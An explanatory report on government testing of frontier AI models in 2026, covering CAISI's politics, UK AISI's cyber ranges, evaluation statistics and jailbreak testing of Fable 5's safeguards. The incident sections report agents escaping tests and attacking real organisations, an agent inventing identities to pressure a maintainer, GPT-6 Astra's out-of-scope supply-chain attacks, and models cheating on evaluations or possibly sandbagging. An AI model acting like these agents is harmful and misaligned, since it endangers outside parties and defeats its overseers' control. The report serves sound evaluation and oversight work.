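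Transformer reports that many regard CAISI's technical staff as among the strongest in Washington, and its head of AI safety is Paul Christiano, who used to lead alignment work at OpenAI. But OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI has been silent since June, so it is impossible to tell whether it found less or reported its findings privately.

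Congress has considered a bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, that would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. That was the most that House spending rules allowed, but it is only about a quarter of the British figure. A draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would authorise $100 million. Legal status would make CAISI harder to abolish or ignore, but neither bill's funding provisions would oblige anyone to act on its findings.

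CAISI has also struggled to keep a director. In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's hostility towards Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, was director when the May agreements were announced but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also been CAISI's acting director. A company deciding whether to give CAISI its most valuable product would have dealt with three different heads in well under a year.

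### CAISI and the White House

In June, about a week after President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies put the order into effect. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, attributes this account to unnamed sources. The same sources say the White House was responsible for removing the May announcement, while it was still finishing the order.

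AP reported in November that CAISI was still publishing nothing, although the White House had declared the order's framework complete in early August. That timing makes the instruction harder to explain as a sensible pause while agencies agreed on what was safe to publish. Some officials saw a struggle over territory from the start. They believed the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing, and that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. OpenAI sided with CAISI and argued for giving it more resources.

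Two former officials told AP that, by November, a White House office had asked CAISI officials to report to it informally. Both spoke anonymously, and the White House did not answer AP's specific questions about CAISI, so the extent of the arrangement is uncertain.

Critics fear that politics will now influence technical findings. White House staff might tone down a worrying result to protect a favoured company, or overstate one to hurt a company the president dislikes. The treatment of Burns makes the second possibility plausible. An informal arrangement is also hard to check because it may leave no record of who asked for a change. Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told AP that the administration is presenting model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy and executive discretion, to the detriment of privacy, consumer protection and civil rights.

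Supporters of the arrangement reply that closeness to the president could bring CAISI prominence and perhaps money. The events of June give them a good argument, because they suggest that a testing body far from power may produce honest results that nobody reads. CAISI apparently tested Anthropic's model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the evaluations had little effect on the decision, which resulted from a contest between advisers and business leaders with access to the president. CAISI had little influence even though it sat inside the department that imposed the export controls.

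The UK's experience suggests that a testing body can work closely with senior government officials and still publish its findings. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre. Yet its findings appear in developers' system cards, and it publishes its own research. Publication is the important difference between UK AISI and CAISI. If CAISI released its methods and main results on a fixed schedule, with only sensitive details removed, outsiders could notice when a finding changed as it passed through the White House, instead of having to trust the people who handled it.

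UK AISI falls short on accountability in some respects. In September 2026, the chair of the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee complained in a letter, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), that a request to meet the institute had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. The date the institute then offered fell in a parliamentary recess.

Private evaluators cannot easily fill the gap CAISI has left. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have both promoted outside evaluation firms, and in September Anthropic promised one such institute "wide-ranging access", according to Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026). But AP notes that the companies can limit what these firms see and stop using them.

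### The American request to go first

In April 2024 the British and American institutes agreed to test advanced models together and share access to them, according to AISI's announcement. Joint testing saves days because both governments can test during the same period. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House wanted the two countries to take turns testing.

Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 to approved partners on 1 September without first giving it to UK AISI, although comparable American organisations had received it. TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* relays the Financial Times' statement that no developer had previously withheld a major model from the institute before launch. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* makes the narrower claim that Anthropic had not done this before with its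 own models, which is safer because the British government discloses little about its tests. Anthropic's only explanation was that the model was available just to a set of American organisations.

Later that month Politico reported that the Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share their newest models with UK AISI until American agencies had tested them. A senior official said that the government wanted to secure American systems first and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report Business Standard carried as *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

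The June order had already put the US government ahead of other trusted partners. The official's reason is a good one for delaying a release to hundreds of customers, some of whom might misuse the model or lose control of it. It is a weaker reason against testing by a close ally's government, unless Washington thought that the model might leak from Britain or that Britain would use it for something other than testing.

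UK AISI can go second and still test a model before release if the Americans finish early enough. Its director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, which is compatible with the Americans having gone first. But if the Americans use most of the time before launch, a British test becomes a formality or happens too late to affect the release, and the British lose weeks in which they might have found something the Americans missed. Because CAISI is not publishing findings, shutting out UK AISI would also remove the main government source of public findings about American models.

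No public document shows a legal order behind the White House's request, but OpenAI and Anthropic had good reason to comply after the June export controls.

The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the administration had reversed the policy and that developers could again give Britain early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The White House and the two companies did not immediately respond to questions about the report. Narayan confirmed the next day that UK AISI would be able to test the latest models before release, and credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked by Bloomberg how durable the arrangement was, he said that a country relying on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK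 To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*.

The European Union has had to wait longer. Its cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 in September after a process that began in the spring, according to TNW's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*. By then, Anthropic's approved partners were using Mythos 5.1.

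## Testing what the model can do

The best public record of how a government tests models for dangerous capabilities comes from the UK. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute had studied more than 30 frontier systems by December 2025, with tests in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology. In 2026 it described several of its hacking tests in detail. CAISI's methods are harder to assess. When CAISI announced its agreements in May, Cybersecurity Dive noted that its testing standards were unclear, and CAISI went quiet the next month.

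### From a threat to a score

Evaluators first work out how a model could cause harm, then design proxy tasks, exercises that stand in for the harmful act. *Declare and Justify* (2024), a paper on regulation, describes this as the usual process at AI companies too. Evaluators cannot let a model attack a real company, so they have it attack a simulated one. For biological weapons, they may run a human uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people with a harmful task or a safe substitute for one. Every proxy depends on an assumption, for example that a model unable to break into the simulation could not break into a real network either. *Declare and Justify* argues that evaluators should state such assumptions explicitly if regulators are to rely on the results.

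UK AISI gives models short challenges and long simulated attacks. In the short challenges, called capture-the-flag, the model has to exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden "flag". The long attacks take place on a cyber range, a simulated network of many machines, where the model has to complete dozens of steps in the right order.

The testers connect the model to a scaffold, a program that lets it run commands and respond to the results. They also set a token budget, which caps how much text the model can process in one attempt. UK AISI allows 2.5 million tokens for its easier challenges, up to 50 million for harder ones and 100 million for a cyber range. It switches off the developer's cyber classifiers and tests the safeguards separately.

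A test score is hard to interpret without a comparison. UK AISI timed human experts on more than a third of its short tasks and used expert estimates for the rest. It uses these times to calculate a model's time horizon, which is how long a human expert would take on tasks that the model completes at a given success rate. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at similar tasks that take an expert 16 minutes, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, which covers results up to May 2026.

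UK AISI compared the model with earlier ones and estimated in November 2025 that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. The newer estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out, so it did not depend on one unusual release. METR's separate tests of software engineering implied a doubling time of 4.2 months.

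Officials also need to know how capable freely downloadable models are, because restricting a new model achieves little if one of them is equally good at hacking. In July 2026 UK AISI found that the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Restricting a leading model may therefore give defenders about half a year, which helps if they use it to fix their systems.

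Governments' earlier tests relied heavily on comparing models. In November and December 2024, the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Raconteur reports that Claude far outperformed other models in biological research, while o1 was about as good as another OpenAI model in that field and worse than it at general reasoning and coding. These comparisons could not show whether any of the models could carry out a whole attack.

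### The simulated attack on a company network

UK AISI built a cyber range called "The Last Ones" to test models on a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. UK AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to complete the attack. The model starts with access to the network, so the exercise does not test whether it can break in.

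AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the whole attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

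The model failed on a different range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. UK AISI drew no firm conclusion about the model's skill with such equipment, because the model got stuck in the ordinary office systems it had to get through first. A failure like this gives officials little reassurance about power stations or waterworks.

In May UK AISI reported results from a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, a version saved later in its development. It completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10, as did the version of Mythos Preview that UK AISI tested in April. Officials deciding in April how widely to share Mythos Preview had results for a weaker version than the one that followed within weeks.

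### What ten attempts can establish

Ten attempts are a small sample. If a model succeeds three times in ten, its true success rate could be anywhere between about 7% and 65% at the usual 95% confidence level, assuming that its chance of success is the same on every attempt and that one attempt does not affect another. With a true rate of about 7%, the model would succeed three or more times in about 2.5% of sets of ten attempts. With a true rate of about 65%, it would succeed three times or fewer in about 2.5% of sets.

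When a model fails every attempt, only the upper limit on its success rate needs calculating. UK AISI gave Claude Opus 4.6 ten attempts at The Last Ones, and it completed none. If *p* is the chance of success on each attempt, the chance of ten failures in a row is (1 − *p*)^10. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit of *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/10), or about 26%.

| Range | Model | Completed | True success rate compatible with the result |
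|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | up to 26% (one-sided) |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, tested in April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts at an attack, a regulator can infer that it can carry out the attack without help, because even one genuine success would show this. The regulator should not quote 30% as the model's reliability, though, because the true success rate could be less than a quarter of that or more than twice as high.

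It is reasonable to infer from 6 successes in 10 attempts that the result was not a fluke. Even if the true success rate were 26%, the bottom of the range, an attacker who tried five times would have a better than three-in-four chance of succeeding at least once.

Zero successes in ten attempts is much weaker evidence of safety than it looks. A model with a true success rate of 26% would fail all ten about one time in twenty, and an attacker who then made ten more attempts would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. To be 95% confident that the rate was below 5%, a regulator would need 59 attempts without a success. At $168 an attempt, the median cost of a successful run in one of UK AISI's later tests, 59 attempts would cost just under $10,000, which is too little to justify stopping at ten.

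The intervals also show that the number of completed attacks alone is weak evidence of differences between models. If three successes were assigned at random among ten attempts by Opus 4.6 and ten by Mythos Preview, all three would go to Mythos Preview about 10% of the time. The average number of steps is better evidence that Mythos Preview was the stronger model, because it uses every attempt, including the failures. The improvement from 3 to 6 successes between the two versions is also uncertain on its own. If nine successes were divided at random between two sets of ten attempts, the split would be at least that uneven about 37% of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely.

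All of this accounts only for luck between attempts on the same network. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) points out that evaluators can make statistical predictions about tasks drawn from the same set, but it is unclear how far an ability shown in one context carries over to another. A hundred more attempts at The Last Ones would give a precise success rate for that network, but officials would still have to guess how the model would perform on a hospital's network.

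### Reasons a score can mislead

Testers may fail to bring out a model's full ability, which evaluators call under-elicitation. Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens on The Last Ones, and UK AISI expected it to do better with more tokens. UK AISI deliberately understates ability in its time horizons by capping every short task at 2.5 million tokens. Without the cap, recent models succeed too often for it to calculate a horizon. A constant cap is sensible for measuring a trend but wrong for a decision about one model, because an attacker has no reason to keep to it.

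The suite of short tasks is also becoming too easy. It has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the newer Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the cap. When two models both score close to the maximum, testers cannot tell which is stronger. Epoch AI says this hid a large gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in developing exploits until harder benchmarks appeared.

Scores can also be too high. In July 2026, UK AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that gets the flag through an unintended shortcut earns the point without showing the skill the task was meant to measure. Testers can catch this only by reading the records of what the model did, which may run to millions of tokens per attempt.

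The lack of defenders is a larger problem for applying the Mythos Preview results to real companies. Nobody was monitoring the simulated network, and the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off alarms. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks it already had access to.

UK AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the American security company SpecterOps. The network had stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route through it. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

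On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that the two OpenAI models solved this cybersecurity simulation in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* gives the counts as 12 of 12 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 11 of 11 for GPT-6 Astra. By the calculation above, their true success rates on it are probably at least 78% and 76%, respectively. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, compared with 42.6 for its predecessor.

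Zero Energy was still easier than a well-run company in some ways. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists UK AISI's caveats:

- The range had automated protection on its machines, but no security team and no human or AI response to the attack.
- One of Windows' built-in defences was off because it did not work well in the simulation.
- The network was small, with no real users or cloud services, which most organisations now rely on.
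- A configuration error gave the models more access at the start than UK AISI had intended.

Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, said the result was no proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks on their own. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* also reports his observation that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. Both judgements can be right, because a simulation without defenders is much better evidence about the many companies whose networks nobody is watching than about the best-protected ones.

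Finally, the version that testers examine may differ from the one that customers get. Epoch AI attributes some of the early disagreement about Mythos Preview to benchmark results from an earlier version that was close to GPT-5.5, so people who called the model overhyped may have been right about the version they saw. A government that publishes a result therefore has to identify the exact version it tested. It also has to list which safeguards were off, because results from a model without safeguards do not show what an ordinary customer could do with it.

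### Tests that reached real organisations

In 2026, some tests of AI models led to break-ins at outside organisations. In July, OpenAI agents that had escaped from an internal hacking test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI confirmed this after Hugging Face made the breach public. The same month, Anthropic reported that Claude models had got into the systems of three organisations during its own tests, because a faulty configuration left an outside company's test environment open to the internet. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) includes among such incidents an OpenAI agent's break-in at the statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Australia's prime minister confirmed that break-in in September.

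In August, UK AISI reported a failure of its own. Between 25 and 28 July, it ran seven models on two cyber ranges to compare the ranges, for a total of 122 runs. In 10 of those runs, agents took actions on the live internet against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code. UK AISI found no resulting harm, but admitted that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

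All of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from a single run, so the other nine runs with such actions were Mythos 5's. That is about 21% of Mythos 5's 43 runs, compared with 3% of GPT-5.6 Sol's. These percentages are a poor guide to how often such actions would occur elsewhere. The runs were not independent, because some agents found and reused what earlier agents had left online, and most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent.

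UK AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access to let them download tools as a human attacker would, so no model had escaped from a closed environment. It had also switched off the developers' classifiers. Nobody had told the agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt led the agent to treat the task as having no permitted solution. UK AISI had no system to monitor the evaluation as it ran, but its general security monitoring detected unusual traffic, and staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

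Willison was surprised that UK AISI had not restricted the agents' network access, and found it "entirely unsurprising" that they then attacked real targets. His criticism is fair, because UK AISI already used finer network controls in all its other evaluations and concedes that it did not reconsider open access quickly enough as models improved. But the set-up does not explain everything. The other five models made 44 runs in the same exercise with no recorded action of this kind, and some Mythos 5 agents went outside the task even when they had correct instructions for solving it.

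UK AISI has since changed how it contains its tests:

- Staff must justify giving a model internet access, which used to be the default for cyber ranges, and UK AISI is building finer network controls into the ranges.
- It is introducing monitoring that can flag or block out-of-scope actions during a run.
- It checks that each task is correctly specified and that a model can solve it by the intended route.
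- It is auditing past evaluations for similar behaviour that may have gone unnoticed.

It also planned an independent review by METR. An October update described the security changes it had made and the work that remained. By the time of the Zero Energy tests, it was running the models without internet access.

Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI introduced stricter isolation for GPT-6 Astra, encrypted its saved versions and monitored sessions in which it used tools. In its account of preparing the model for release, OpenAI treats both criminal misuse and unauthorised action by the model as possible causes of severe harm, and says that protection has to begin during development.

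Containment makes tests less realistic. A model without internet access cannot download the tools a real attacker would use, so its score may understate what it could do outside the test. UK AISI hopes that finer controls will let it keep most of the realism. Until they do, evaluators have to choose between a test that may underestimate the model's ability and one that may harm people outside the test.

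### Testing for unrequested attacks

After the July incident, UK AISI built simulations to find out whether other models would behave similarly. It tested GPT-6 Astra before its public release by giving the model security work in a simulated environment with a simulated internet, so that no attack could reach a live system. The cyber classifiers were again off.

UK AISI reported in September that Astra completed a supply-chain attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. In a supply-chain attack, an attacker tampers with software that other people will later use. Astra also created fake identities to deceive developers. It still occasionally completed an attack after UK AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed, local systems were in scope.

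The newer model often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model did. It received an automated reply to use its best judgement, and sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had written in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A human supervisor who answered "no" might have prevented some of these attacks. But companies increasingly run agents for long periods with nobody available to answer, so the automated reply is a plausible condition to test.

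UK AISI's main stated limitation is that the model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently. A model may do things it would avoid with real people if it thinks the people in a test are fictional, or behave better than usual if it suspects it is being assessed. Removing every clue is difficult. In April 2026, UK AISI placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment, on its research platform, and the agent identified the institute by name despite initial countermeasures.

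Whether a model recognizes that it is being tested matters less when testers measure ability, because a model that completes a hard attack has the skill whether or not it believes the target is real. It could still hide an ability by failing on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. When testers measure conduct, this recognition can make both good and bad results less reliable. Reading the model's reasoning is also becoming a less dependable check. OpenAI found that Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling what appears in its written chain of thought.

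OpenAI's own tests were more favourable to the model. The company reports in its system card that Astra stays within its authorised scope better than GPT-5.6 Sol does. In a simulation built on more than 54,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct against its operators' intentions. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's awareness of being evaluated limits what these results show.

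The British and OpenAI results do not necessarily conflict. Most coding tasks give a model no reason to attack anyone, whereas UK AISI created situations in which an attack might help. A model could behave better than its predecessor in everyday work and worse when it is stuck on a hard security problem. The British figure is more useful to a regulator deciding how closely a security company should supervise the model, and OpenAI's to one estimating how often the model will misbehave in ordinary software work.

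UK AISI built its simulations from an incident that had already happened, so they are good at finding the same kind of failure in a new model. They are less suited to finding failures that no earlier model has shown, and larger samples would not change that. The institute calls detecting such failures "an urgent and open technical question".

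## Judging whether the safeguards are strong enough

A developer can release a model with a dangerous capability if its safeguards keep ordinary users from using that capability. On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went to the public with strong safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer, went to a small group of trusted partners. Without safeguards, the model turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in 88.4% of attempts, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two versions. When Fable 5's safeguards detect a request of this kind, they usually pass it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which succeeded in 8.8% of attempts.

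To judge Fable 5, officials need to know how hard it is to get past its safeguards and what a user gains by doing so.

### The layers around a model

Fable 5 combines refusal training, classifiers, account checks and monitoring. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that no single layer is a perfect defence.

The cyber classifier screens all traffic with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a second language model trained to assess them, and the classifier uses both results to decide whether to block.

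Using a second model to check the requests a probe flags can greatly reduce false alarms. For illustration, suppose the probe wrongly flags 10% of harmless requests and the second model wrongly confirms a fifth of those flags. The system then blocks only 2% of harmless requests. But a harmful request that the probe misses never reaches the second model. If each stage catches 99.5% of the harmful requests that reach it, the two together stop about 99% (0.995 × 0.995).

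Refusal training can stop some of the harmful requests that the classifiers miss. If the classifiers miss 1% of harmful requests and the model refuses 90% of all harmful requests it is given, only 0.1% get an answer, provided the two layers fail independently. They may not, because a prompt that disguises a harmful purpose may well get past both.

Account checks and monitoring matter because attackers can try repeatedly. With a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, an attacker has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. If the company closes the account after ten attempts, the chance falls to just under 10%. But the attacker can start again with a new account unless the company checks customers' identities.

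### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

Attackers and defenders often ask for the same thing. After putting Fable 5 back on the market, Anthropic explained how its classifiers sort cyber requests into four categories:

- Prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware or sabotaging a water supply, help attackers far more than defenders. The classifiers should block all of them.
- High-risk dual use covers much of what professional security testers do, including developing exploits. Fable 5 blocks these requests until Anthropic has better ways of limiting access to people it knows to be legitimate.
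- Low-risk dual use leans towards defence. It includes scanning public systems and finding flaws that other models can already find. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large share.
- Benign use includes debugging, installing patches and taking malware apart to study it. If the classifiers block such a request, they have probably made a mistake.

Anthropic deliberately blocks some requests that it considers probably harmless, and calls this a safety margin. Only requests that look clearly safe get through, so a user who gets slightly past the classifiers reaches something in the margin, which is unlikely to do harm. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

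A wide margin blocks many harmless requests for each harmful one it catches, because harmful requests are rare. Suppose a model receives 10 million requests a day, 10,000 (0.1%) of them harmful. The table compares two settings of the same classifier. The first catches 99% of the harmful requests and blocks 2% of the harmless ones, and the second is more cautious. All the figures are invented.

| | Normal setting | Wider safety margin |
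|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests caught | 9,900 (99%) | 9,990 (99.9%) |
| Harmful requests let through | 100 | 10 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 199,800 (2%) | 499,500 (5%) |
| Share of blocked requests that are harmful | about 5% | about 2% |

Even at the normal setting, about 19 of every 20 blocked requests are harmless. The wider margin stops 90 more harmful requests a day but also blocks 299,700 more harmless ones, or 3,330 for each additional harmful request. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how serious the 90 requests are, which a catch rate doesn't measure. It may be worthwhile if one of them would have led to an attack on a hospital, but may not be if they all concerned flaws that any scanner can find.

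At launch, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards activated in under 5% of sessions on average, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* reports. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its general index. The figures count different things, and neither separates harmful requests from harmless ones, so neither is a false-alarm rate. Programmers who used Fable 5 through its API, the interface for connecting software to the model, got no answer after a block unless they had switched the fallback on.

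### How testers attack the safeguards

Some safeguard tests measure coverage, meaning how often the classifiers catch undisguised harmful requests. In one set of hacking exercises, Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after 27 turns on average. An evaluator would therefore also want to know how much the model had achieved by then.

Robustness tests measure how well the safeguards withstand people trying to get past them. Anthropic built a set of offensive tasks, such as creating ransomware, that its older models Opus 4.6 and 4.7 could usually complete. If an attacker fails to get Fable 5 to do one of these tasks, the safeguards are probably why, since the model is capable of doing it. Most of the testers in the table used these tasks, and Anthropic's system card reports all the results.

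| Tester | What they attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 with its launch safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days | Answers to single hacking questions within hours; later, several steps of longer attacks, but not reliably whole ones |
| Public bug bounty, which paid people for jailbreaks | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task |
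| Private bug bounty | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None successful |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 with its usual safeguards |
| Trajectory Labs, a contractor | Mostly Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards | Five days to adapt an earlier jailbreak | A Firefox exploit and some simpler tasks |
| An unnamed outside partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No harmful answers to single questions |

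None of these testers found a universal jailbreak, which would unblock most or all hacking tasks. A universal jailbreak is more dangerous than one that works on a single task because the attacker does not need a new jailbreak for each step of an attack.

Publicly known jailbreaks failed against Fable 5, but UK AISI's specialists got it to answer single questions within a few hours. Passing a test based on known jailbreaks shows that the developer has dealt with old attacks, but it is poor evidence about what a skilled team could devise. UK AISI warned against using its times to compare Fable 5's robustness with that of other models, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods. The testing was still under way when the model went on sale.

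Anthropic's launch claim that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak should also be treated with caution. The figure appears to come largely from the public bug bounty. Anthropic itself notes that participants attacked a different model with similar defences, and that they could not automate their attacks through the API or return to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked, both of which a real attacker might do.

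Anthropic says it expects the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. UK AISI's result is broadly consistent with that for long attacks but not for single questions. Whether officials find this acceptable depends on which harms they fear, since a single answer might be enough to help someone exploit one flaw, while taking over a company's network requires dozens of steps.

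Outsiders can check little of this. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results in the card, partly because they rely on Anthropic's internal testing software. Simula adds that such practices are common in the industry and that Anthropic discloses more than OpenAI and Google do on some points. The automated attacker is also internal, so outsiders cannot reproduce the 5% figure either. UK AISI's findings are brief but deserve more weight because they are the only ones in the table from a government body, although Anthropic published them.

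### The bypass of June 2026

Three days after the launch, the US government ordered export controls on both versions, after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. The model had identified several software flaws for them and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* notes that the safeguards were supposed to block this kind of use.

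Anthropic accepted that the bypass worked but argued that it gave an attacker almost nothing. It tested other models on the same problems and reported that several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, found the same flaws. It also reported that every model it tested could write the same demonstration, even Claude Haiku 4.5, a small, older model. By this account, the researchers had reached the safety margin but none of the skills that made the model dangerous. CyberScoop quotes a security expert who denied that this was a bypass and called it defenders' routine process of finding, fixing and testing.

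Comparing models in this way is a good test of what the researchers obtained, but it is weaker evidence of what someone else could have obtained by developing their technique further. Anthropic had earlier reported that testers from CAISI and UK AISI used an automated system to turn a less effective jailbreak into an effective universal one. UK AISI's testers also extended their first bypass of Fable 5 from single questions to multi-step tasks in about two days. Officials therefore had some reason to treat a minor bypass as a warning, although no public evidence shows that Amazon's technique could have become a serious bypass.

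Anthropic trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. In the rest, according to Anthropic, the model may give information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure covers one known technique and doesn't directly measure how well the classifier blocks others. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

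According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". CAISI does not appear to have made a public statement, and officials had told CAISI that month to stop publishing assessments. The closest official statement is a post by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes him as saying that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". He did not say how strong the safeguards were.

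If Anthropic reports CAISI's view correctly, the government's own testers thought highly even of the safeguards that the Amazon researchers had bypassed. In that case, either the order was not based on CAISI's technical judgement, or officials considered even very strong safeguards inadequate. A person close to Anthropic said the government had also tested Fable 5 before launch and approved its release, according to the Miami Herald. If so, officials approved, restricted and reapproved the model within three weeks without publishing the standard they applied.

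### Grading a jailbreak

With Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The draft covers only hacking and has five levels, from CJS-0 ("informational") to CJS-4 ("critical"). CJS stands for Cyber Jailbreak Severity, and each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score a jailbreak on four axes:

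- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools already available, including other AI models.
- Breadth is the number of different targets or tasks on which the technique works. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could find or obtain the technique.

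The sum of the scores determines the level, except that a jailbreak with no capability gain is CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. Assessors may raise the calculated level, for instance if the developer has no quick fix, but they may not lower it.

Two invented cases show how the axes interact.

| | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| What the user gets | An explanation of one old flaw that common scanners already find | Working exploits for unknown flaws in many kinds of software |
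| Capability gain | None | Very high |
| Breadth | Zero | High |
| Ease of weaponisation | High: it works on the first try | High: anyone who knows the technique needs only a few tries |
| Discoverability | Full score: it is on a public forum | Zero: one researcher found it after months of work and told only the developer |
| Level | CJS-0 | Probably CJS-3 or CJS-4 |

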